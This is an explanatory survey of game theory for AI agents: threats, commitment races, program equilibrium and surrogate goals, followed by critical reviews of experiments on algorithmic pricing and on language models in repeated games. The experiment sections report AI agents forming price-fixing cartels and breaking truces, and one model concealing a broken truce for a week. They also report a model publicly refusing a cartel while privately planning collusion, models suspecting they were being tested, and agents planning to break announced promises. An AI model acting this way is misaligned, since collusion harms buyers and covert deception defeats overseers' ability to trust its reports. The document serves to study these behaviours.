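A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline that gives the target time to comply without letting it put off the decision forever. Often the only believable way to compel is to start the punishment and continue until the target complies. The threatener must therefore choose a punishment that it can bear until then and stop afterwards. In 1945, French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew, rather than trying to expel the troops. Schelling says this worked.

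The target must also believe that complying will end the matter. Each quiet day confirms this in deterrence, but in compellence the target has to guess whether one concession will lead to another demand, which is the usual problem with paying a blackmailer. Schelling says his vague threats to get angry sometimes failed because one of his children pointed out to another that he was already angry.

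An agent that controls a database can deter another agent from overwriting its records by locking them in advance. To make the other agent hand over part of its computing budget, the first agent would have to slow down the other's queries, set a deadline and convince the other that it would stop once the other complied. Schelling thought a long record of keeping one's word could support such an assurance, but an agent cannot build that record if its counterparts lose their memory after each episode.

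### Threats that raise a shared risk

Some disasters are so bad for both sides that neither could credibly threaten to cause one deliberately. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead. He imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where both might slip.

Suppose the target loses 2 units of payoff if it yields and 20 if disaster occurs. If it stands firm while the risk of disaster is $r$, its expected loss is $20r$, so it yields once $r$ exceeds 10%. The threatener therefore only has to be willing to run a risk slightly above 10%, even if it would never choose the disaster itself.

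But the threatener may face the same losses, and the target may be trying to make the threatener yield. If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will back down first, it expects to face the risk only half the time. The expected loss from standing firm is then $10r$, and each side holds out until the risk reaches 20%. At 15%, both stand firm, although either would have yielded to an opponent it knew would never yield.

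Small steps make things worse. Let the crisis proceed in rounds, each with a 2% chance of disaster if neither side yields. Yielding now costs 2. Standing firm for one more round and then yielding costs nothing if the other side yields first. If the other side stands firm too, it costs

$$0.02 \times 20 + 0.98 \times 2 = 2.36$$

Standing firm is therefore better if the other side has more than about a 15% chance of yielding. The number of rounds already played doesn't affect this threshold, because the risk from those rounds has passed. If both sides hold out for 20 rounds, the total risk is 33%, more than three times what either would have accepted in one step.

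In one equilibrium, each side has about a 15% chance of yielding in each round. About 5% of crises then end in disaster, and each side loses 2 on average, the same as if it had yielded at the start. In other equilibria, one side yields immediately because it is certain that the other never will.

Kreps and Wilson found a similar struggle in a version of the chain-store game that involves no disaster. The chain faces the same competitor repeatedly, and neither side knows whether the other is tough. Each therefore has a reputation to protect, and both could keep fighting even when both are almost certain to lose in the short run. In each round, a player who isn't tough gives in with a small probability and otherwise dares the other side to continue.

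### Programs that can read each other's code

A program might commit itself just by showing its code, without an irreversible act like a general's burning of a bridge. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a model in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program before choosing an action. Suppose the two petrol stations play their prisoner's dilemma once, and both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep the price high. Otherwise, undercut." Both then earn 3. If one station submits anything else, the other undercuts it, and it earns at most 1.

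Cooperation is thus an equilibrium even in a single round with no reputation at stake. The threat to undercut is credible because the program carries it out automatically. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for such programs, so they can support very unequal bargains as well as fair ones.

But one extra space in the text would turn cooperation into conflict. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs simulate each other, on average about twenty levels deep, until one level cooperates outright and every level above copies it. Their texts don't need to be identical. A program that always undercuts earns an average of 1.2 against this one, far less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

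A language-model agent's behaviour depends mostly on billions of parameters that nobody can read as a strategy. A counterpart with access to the parameters could partly get around this by running the model to simulate the agent. Neither reading nor simulation helps if an operator shows one program and runs another, so the parties would need a trusted intermediary or hardware that certifies which program is running. The theory fits short published programs best, such as automated contracts.

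### Commitment races

If a visible commitment forces others to adapt, every agent has a reason to commit first. In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called the resulting danger "commitment races". Agents may rush to commit before thinking carefully about the consequences, and may end up with incompatible commitments.

Two agents must divide 10 units of computing time, which they split equally by default. If one commits to accepting no less than 8, the other does best to accept 2. If both make this commitment, neither gets anything. If $q$ is the probability that the other agent commits, committing yields $8(1-q)$ on average and not committing yields $5(1-q)+2q$, so committing is better whenever $q$ is below 60%. In the equilibrium where each agent independently commits with 60% probability, both commit in 36% of negotiations, and those negotiations collapse.

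A commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time, so speed of thought alone gives no advantage. This also gives agents a reason to avoid learning about each other's commitments, which may lead to more clashes. An agent that hasn't seen a commitment has no reason to give in to it, and if others expect this, they have less reason to commit against that agent.

Another objection is that a sensible agent would adopt a general policy of refusing to reward aggressive commitments. But that policy is itself a commitment, and two agents with different ideas of what is fair could each see the other as the aggressor. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a softer policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Here, an agent could accept 2 units with a probability of 60%. Committing to 8 would then earn the other agent 4.8 on average, less than the 5 from an equal split. This removes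 the gain from exploitation without making every disagreement end in disaster, but 40% of negotiations with an agent that commits anyway would still fail.

### Making carried-out threats less harmful

Other proposals are meant to reduce the damage when threats fail. For example, a threatener might demand 2 units and say it will otherwise delete data worth 20 units to the target's owner. If the target's agent refuses 10% of the time, and the threatener deletes the data each time it refuses, the owner loses data worth an average of 2 units per threat.

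The owner could give the agent a surrogate goal, an added goal whose violation does no real harm. For instance, the agent could treat losing a worthless dummy file exactly as it treats losing the data. If the threatener then threatens the dummy file instead, the agent pays as often as before. The threatener's income is unchanged, but when the agent refuses, the owner loses only the dummy file.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a general theory of such changes in 2021. It covers people who delegate a game to agents whose behaviour those people cannot predict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have, whatever the agents would have done under them, so nobody has to estimate how likely the agents are to clash. But the agents must play the new game as they would have played the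 old one, with only the outcomes changed.

The owner has a motive to break this condition, because once refusing no longer harms the owner, the owner would prefer the agent to refuse every time. A threatener who suspects this will go back to threatening the real data. The owner therefore has to show that the agent is as willing to pay as before, which raises the same verification problem as program equilibrium.

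The parties might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé (2024) studied programs that read each other's code and can renegotiate a bad outcome. They proved that players whose beliefs meet mild conditions prefer to use such programs, and that this guarantees each player a minimum payoff without prior agreement on a particular improvement. Even a successful surrogate goal only reduces the harm from threats that are carried out, and the target still gives in to threats as often as before.

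### Predictions for experiments

If agents try to maximize their payoffs, they should rarely retaliate when it lowers their own payoff in a single encounter or in the last round of a game whose length they know. An agent that does so may be repeating behavior it learned in training, or may value something the payoffs don't include.

Agents that are building a reputation should retaliate more readily when many rivals are still to come, and less readily near the end. Counting price wars is a poor test of this, because a successful reputation prevents them. Milgrom and Roberts prove that as rivals' initial doubt about the chain store shrinks towards zero, the probability that it ever fights also shrinks towards zero, but the deterrent effect does not disappear. An experimenter would therefore need scripted competitors that enter the market regardless of the agent's reputation.

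The chain should also be less willing to fight if it knows that later competitors can't see what it did, because it then gains nothing by fighting. A returning rival can have the same effect as other observers, since Kreps and Wilson's one-sided game has the same equilibrium when a single competitor gets all the chances to enter. Experimenters can test whether observation matters by deleting the rivals' memory and telling the chain's agent about the deletion.

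Game theory predicts that demands for action work better with a deadline, and that threats that depend on reputation become less effective as the known end of an interaction approaches. When risk rises in steps, an agent's willingness to hold out should depend on the risk of the next step and how likely the other side is to yield, but not on the risks it has already taken. Researchers could test this last prediction in simulated nuclear crises by giving agents the same next step after different amounts of earlier risk.

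## Experiments with agents that set prices

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

The grim-trigger calculation assumes that both petrol stations know their payoffs. A pricing program often lacks this information and has to find out which prices are profitable by trying them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two such programs would end up competing or colluding. The agents started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to collude.

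The agents used Q-learning, a table-based form of reinforcement learning from 1989. The table has a row for every situation $s$ and a column for every price $a$. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted profit from charging $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing well afterwards. In this experiment, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. After each period, the agent corrects the one entry it has just used:

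$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose the old entry is 6.00, the agent earns 0.32, and the best entry in the new row is 6.40. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new entry is $0.85 \times 6.00 + 0.15 \times (0.32 + 0.95 \times 6.40) = 6.06$. The agent picks prices at random at first and, over time, increasingly picks the price with the highest entry in the current row.

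In the simulated market, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Each can choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, and each would earn about 0.22. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34 on each. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain

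$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. It is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. If both sellers charge 1.78, for example, it is about 0.87.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning parameters. They treated a session as finished when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% in every setting, and 85% in the one they studied most closely. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

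### What happened after a forced price cut

High prices could also mean that the agents had failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues used "collusion" in the economists' narrower sense, which requires rewards and punishments that make undercutting unprofitable, so they had to check whether the agents punished a rival that cut its price.

The researchers first removed the conditions that punishment needs. In this market, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is at least about 0.4. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, of which up to 12 percentage points could come from rounding to the available prices. Agents with no memory of past prices also ended up charging close to the competitive price.

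After the agents had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. In sessions where both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting agent's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both agents set even lower prices in the next period before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that punishment would explain this overshooting, but a simple drift back to the system's resting point would not.

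Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and found the same pattern. But when they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already reported such price wars. These price cuts alone don't rule out a punishment rule, because an agent following such a rule could punish every departure from the usual price, up or down.

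A stronger objection comes from calculating each agent's most profitable plan against its partner's fixed strategy, including plans that keep deviating for many periods. Switching to that plan raised the agent's discounted profits by 17.5% on average, and at least one agent could have gained by switching in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. On this account, prices stayed high because the agents stopped experimenting before they discovered these more profitable plans. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the trained agents with a scripted seller that followed grim trigger and opened with a high price, 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation.

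These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and that agents lost only 0.2% on average by not playing optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes, although Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, because most of the new pairs trained for a fixed 2 million periods. In five pairs that followed the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to settle the question.

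Buyers pay the high price under either explanation, so both count as collusion if collusion is defined by its effect. But if nothing deters the most profitable deviation, the high price is fragile, because a rival that plans better could profit by undercutting it.

### Slow learning and dependence on the design

With moderate learning settings, the agents needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Few firms would tolerate waiting that long with agents often charging random prices for much of that time.

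Calvano and colleagues replied that profits start to rise long before learning ends, that periods in financial markets can be very short, and that a firm could train its agent in a simulation before using it. They tested this last idea by giving trained agents new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also gave trained agents new partners, but with learning switched off. Prices had been about 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and fell to 13% after the swap. Training in a simulation therefore seems to help a seller learn to collude with a new rival faster, but not to collude with it immediately.

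Faster algorithms answer the objection better. A review article, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes agents that replace the table with a neural network, so that each result also changes the estimates for similar situations. They appear to learn to collude faster, though with somewhat lower profits. But when one faced a table-based agent, it exploited the slower learner instead of colluding with it.

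Prices also depend on details of the learning procedure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted agents also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, using what those prices would have earned. The number of available prices matters too, though the size of the effect differs between studies. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%, whereas in the newer study prices rose only 24% of the way to the monopoly level.

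*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that most of these experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widespread in commercial pricing. The experiments show that simple learning algorithms can arrive at high prices on their own, but not whether commercial pricing software, such as that used by petrol stations, does the same.

### Language models as sellers

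A language-model agent can skip most of this learning, because it has already learned what a price war is from its training data. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a market based on the one above. In each period, each agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written earlier. It then updated the notes and chose its next price.

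Within a few hundred periods, the agents charged prices clearly above the competitive level. *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* (Ghaemi, 2026), a survey, cites this study and another as finding prices 15–25% above that level. In the original Q-learning market, even the monopoly price is only 31% above the competitive price.

Fish and her co-authors also compared two sets of instructions. Both asked for the highest long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One included a warning against undermining profitability, and the other a reminder that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but they were noticeably higher with the warning, and the notes written by agents given the warning contained more concern about price wars. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

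GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are far more capable. Newer experiments have also let sellers talk to each other and have simulated running a business, where pricing is only one part of the work.

### An auction with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction with three buyers and three sellers, all language models, mostly from 2025. Each game lasted eight rounds. In each round, sellers submitted asks and buyers submitted bids without seeing the others' current offers, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the ask and the bid. A seller could therefore get a higher price by asking for more, as long as it still found a match. Its main risk was that another seller would ask for less.

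The agents could send each other messages or stay silent. They were instructed to maximize profit but were not told how to use the messages. Sellers nevertheless proposed minimum asks, told each other not to undercut, and arranged to take turns getting the best trade. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent wrote to the other sellers, "We've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83."

OpenAI's model o3 then read the logs and gave the conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. These are the shares of games in which the named model scored 7 or more:

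| Model | Games scored 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19% |

These percentages are unreliable. The scorer was a single model that was also a contestant, so any quirk in how it judged illegality affects the whole ranking, including its own place. Some of its scores are also odd. In a variant where sellers could not message each other, a DeepSeek R1 agent told a buyer to bid 50 against its own ask of 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut the other sellers. The scorer gave this 10 out of 10. The agents may have been subverting the sealed auction, but undercutting competitors is the opposite of fixing a minimum price.

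The scores also depend on what agents wrote, and messages about high prices do not commit agents to those prices. Measuring how much buyers lost would require comparing prices with those in the same auctions without messages. The prompt also described each agent as a mere "execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, so some agents may have assumed that they were not responsible for checking whether their trades were legal. The logs are good evidence that many models will propose a cartel under such a prompt, but weak evidence about which model is most inclined to do so.

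### Competing vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses. According to Epoch AI, an agent in the company's Vending-Bench 2 benchmark runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and paying daily fees. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email each other.

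Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street and wrote to each other under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted on Reece's blog (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14 after the others had agreed.

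Suppose the three machines split the customers equally at $2.15. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 gives up one cent of its 65-cent margin, so it profits from undercutting once its share of customers rises from 33.3% to about 34%. The promise to keep to the floor was not binding, yet the other two agents relied on it.

The models often broke such agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts don't show which model was the least reliable partner, because a model that agrees to more truces has more to break. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Opus 5 broke a truce with Kimi K3 and did not reveal this for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. In the petrol-station game, a week's delay in noticing a price cut would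 raise the threshold for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.91.

Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler, without being instructed to, and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices, a form of pressure that the simple pricing games don't allow. At one point it recognized that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products. A few days before Andon Labs published these results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models in its own tests. The two findings are compatible, since Anthropic's tests did not have the agent compete with others for a year.

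In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as large. It may have formed more cartels partly because it sent more emails, although Andon Labs doesn't think this fully explains the difference.

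The models' written reasoning suggests that they refuse to fix prices for different reasons. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model as turning down a price agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that refuses only because it fears punishment may agree once it thinks nobody is checking. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An overseer who saw only the emails would have counted the refusal as good conduct.

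Some of the models suspected that they were in a simulation, and Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the simulation's designers might have built in. The models may therefore behave differently in a real business, though nobody has established in which direction. So much happens in a simulated year that it is also hard to tell what led to a given price agreement. Researchers could find out more by resuming saved runs with one thing changed, as Cahyono did with the peer-review game.

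### Two sellers that use the same model

Sellers can also end up with matching prices because they take advice from the same source. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse two sellers that rely on the same language model for their prices. They describe the model with two numbers, its propensity (its internal bias towards recommending a high price) and its output fidelity (how closely its recommendations follow that bias). Retraining changes the propensity over time.

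Cao and Hu prove that prices always end up competitive below a critical level of fidelity. Above that level, competitive and collusive pricing are both stable, and the initial propensity determines which one results.

A simplified example shows how such a threshold can arise. It uses the petrol stations' payoffs but is not Cao and Hu's own calculation. Each day, the model leans towards either the high or the low price, and each station's recommendation has an independent 90% chance of matching that lean. Retraining then makes the model lean more often towards whichever recommended price earned more on average.

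| Share of days the model leans high | Average payoff after a high recommendation | Average payoff after a low one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.07 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| 95% | 2.69 | 3.57 |

The outcome of retraining depends on whether the model starts by leaning high on more or less than about 9% of days. If it starts at 5%, low recommendations earn more, and retraining removes the high ones. If it starts at 50%, high recommendations earn more, because the stations usually receive the same one and earn 3 each. Retraining then raises the share of days on which the model leans high to about 85%, where the two kinds of recommendation earn the same. Above that share, low recommendations earn more, because a station that receives a stray one is probably competing with a station that charges the high price.

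If the recommendations match the lean only 70% of the time, the stations often receive different recommendations, and the one with the low price earns 5. Low recommendations then earn more on average whatever the starting point, so the stations end up competing. If the match is perfect, the stations always charge the same price and each earn either 3 or 1, so any initial lean towards high prices grows until collusion is complete. Cao and Hu's model also produces this last result. They find occasional low recommendations in the collusive outcome, and note that these give the sellers plausible deniability.

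Firms want high fidelity for ordinary reasons. A manager who asks the same question twice wants the same answer, and engineers make a model's output reproducible by reducing its randomness. This could push a pricing model over the threshold without anyone intending to raise prices. Retraining less often saves money but adds to the risk, because the model then learns from larger batches of results. In a small batch, a few price cuts that happen to do well can move the model back towards competition, but in a large batch such luck averages out. If the model starts on the collusive side, the probability of collusion approaches 1 as the batches grow.

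The argument assumes that the model is retrained on the sellers' own results. Two shops could hardly change a general-purpose model that serves millions of users. The danger is more realistic for a specialized pricing service that retrains its model on its clients' profits, especially if those clients compete with one another.

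## Experiments in which language models play repeated games

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

It is easier to tell why an agent acted as it did in a game with two players and two options than in a simulated business, because the best reply to a given partner is usually easy to calculate. Elif Akata and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments of this kind in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025). GPT-4 and some older models played ten rounds at a time against each other and against simple scripted partners.

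GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, but it was unforgiving. If a scripted partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 kept defecting to the end. This raised its score against that partner, which never retaliated. But two agents that behaved this way would keep defecting against each other after a single mistake.

GPT-4 was worse at coordinating. In one game, the players want to choose the same option but have different favourites, like a couple who want to go out together but disagree about where. They can solve this by taking turns, but when the scripted partner did so, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move before choosing, so it could apparently recognise the pattern but did not act on it unprompted. Sobotka and colleagues later found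 a similar gap between models' beliefs about an opponent and the models' own choices.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models performed similarly in coordination games but differed widely in games like the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often some of them cooperated overall, and how often right after their partner had cooperated or defected.

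| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline result is the 48-fold gap between the top and bottom of the first column, but that gap compares models tested under two different designs. Sixteen mostly smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other as well as scripted partners. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only scripted partners, and only once per combination. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more often when its partners do, so the overall rates are not strictly comparable. The second column depends less on the choice of partners, and its gap is almost as large.

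Cooperation also changed across model generations. It fell in OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose in Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. All six models were tested in the same design, so a difference in partners can't explain these trends. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so OpenAI's decline may be limited to its small models.

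GPT-5 Mini cooperates about an eighth as often as GPT-4o Mini and defects about twice as often. Affonso wrongly says that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times more often. The 33-fold change was the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Affonso is still right to warn firms about upgrading, because a firm that had tested the old model would know little about the new one. Affonso also concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation does. This fits Anthropic, whose four frontier models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. Knowing the developer would not have helped a buyer of OpenAI's models much, because their rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

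### The last round

Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds, usually ten, so a player maximizing its points should defect in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's previous move, defecting only in the last round earns the most points. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected from the start.

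Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the tenth and last. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the end. The table supports a simpler explanation, because a model that plays tit-for-tat without regard to the end of the game could produce the same figure as one that values cooperation. If Opus 4.6 kept responding to its partner's previous move at its usual rates, it would cooperate in 57% of last rounds as long as about 59% of its partners had cooperated in the ninth.

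Affonso also calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", because they almost never cooperate right after a defection, and compares them to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat never does so either. The two strategies differ only once the partner has gone back to cooperating, which is the situation Akata and colleagues created for GPT-4.

### Changing the game instead of the model

If a model's inclination to cooperate can change with the next release, an operator may prefer rules under which even selfish agents cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such mechanisms in four games: the prisoner's dilemma; a three-player game about contributing to a common fund; a game in which one player must trust another to share a return; and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a price and gains by naming one slightly below the other's. The six players were Claude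 Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points.

All the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected when they played a game only once, with no mechanism. In the results below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results when models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

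| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

A mediator is a third party that can choose on a player's behalf and publishes its rule in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. A contract changes the payoffs instead. In one version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players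 agree that a lone defector must pay the other 2, defecting against a cooperator brings only 1, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

The agents designed these rules themselves. Each proposed a mediator or contract, all voted, and they played under the winner. The group needed only one good proposal, which helped the weaker models. But those models still had to use the winning proposal, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating would have benefited them. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the others did, then randomised to "stay unpredictable".

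### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

Repeated play with the same partner recovered 59% of the possible gain, but reputation recovered at most 32% when the partner changed every round. In theory reputation can work just as well, because a player who defects can expect the next partner to see it and defect in return. The models did punish defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

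In the common-fund game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini also defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before there was any record to judge. A few early defections can then spread. Suppose B defects against A, and in the next round C sees B's record and punishes B by defecting. D, who meets C next, sees a defection on C's record and has to work out whether C was cheating or punishing a cheat. This problem is much smaller with a fixed partner, because each player knows what it did to provoke the other.

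D could resolve this by checking the record of the partner C had punished. Tewolde and colleagues gave the agents this information in one version, and cooperation was slightly lower than without it. Shorter records also worked better, so the models may handle long histories badly. Uncertainty about the other player's intentions appeared in 58% of the models' written reasoning under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms.

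The chance of another round was 80% in the main experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also tried 70% and 90%, and found no effect on cooperation between fixed partners. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least 50%. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium in all three cases, so the result doesn't show that the models ignore the future. A 40% chance would have been a better test.

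### Selection for higher payoffs

Selection favoured cooperative models only when the game included a mechanism to support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the shares of those with above-average payoffs grow over 1,000 steps, as if users were switching to agents that earned more. With no mechanism, this eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated much. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that failed to cooperate lost share, and those that remained earned almost the full cooperative payoff.

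The calculation reweights the results of matches that the six models had already played, with three runs of each combination, so no model learned anything during this process. A new model trained to exploit contracts or mediators might find weaknesses that none of these six found, so the near-perfect scores don't show that the mechanisms would still work under real training.

Contracts and mediators also need an enforcer, which will enforce bad agreements as well as good ones. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own price floor by one cent in the vending-machine competition, and a contract with a fine for undercutting would have prevented this. The paper warns that its results could be used for collusion.

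### Promises that agents planned to break

*CoopEval* measured whether agents cooperated, but not whether they did what they said they would do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. After each round, the agents saw everything the others had said and done, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

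In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap meal gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Switching to the expensive meal adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 1.2 to that diner's share of the bill, because the others pay the rest. If everyone reasons this way, each diner's enjoyment minus cost is 2, instead of the 3 it would be if everyone ordered cheap meals.

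The three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, all followed their announcements in some games and broke them in others. The table shows selected results for groups whose agents all used the same model. The last column gives the share of broken announcements that the agent had already planned to break.

| Model and game | Announcements broken | Planned beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, going to a bar that is fun only if under half the group goes | 98.6% | 100% |
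| Llama, restaurant bill | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, restaurant bill | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2, fishing in a shared lake | 74.2% | 54% |
| Claude, volunteering for a task that one player must do | 61.9% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteering | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude, joint project that rewards the lowest effort | 0% | – |

The paper's claim that agents had planned over 90% of their deviations holds for the top three rows but not in general. In the volunteering game, most of GPT-5.2's deviations were changes of plan made after it received the other agents' messages.

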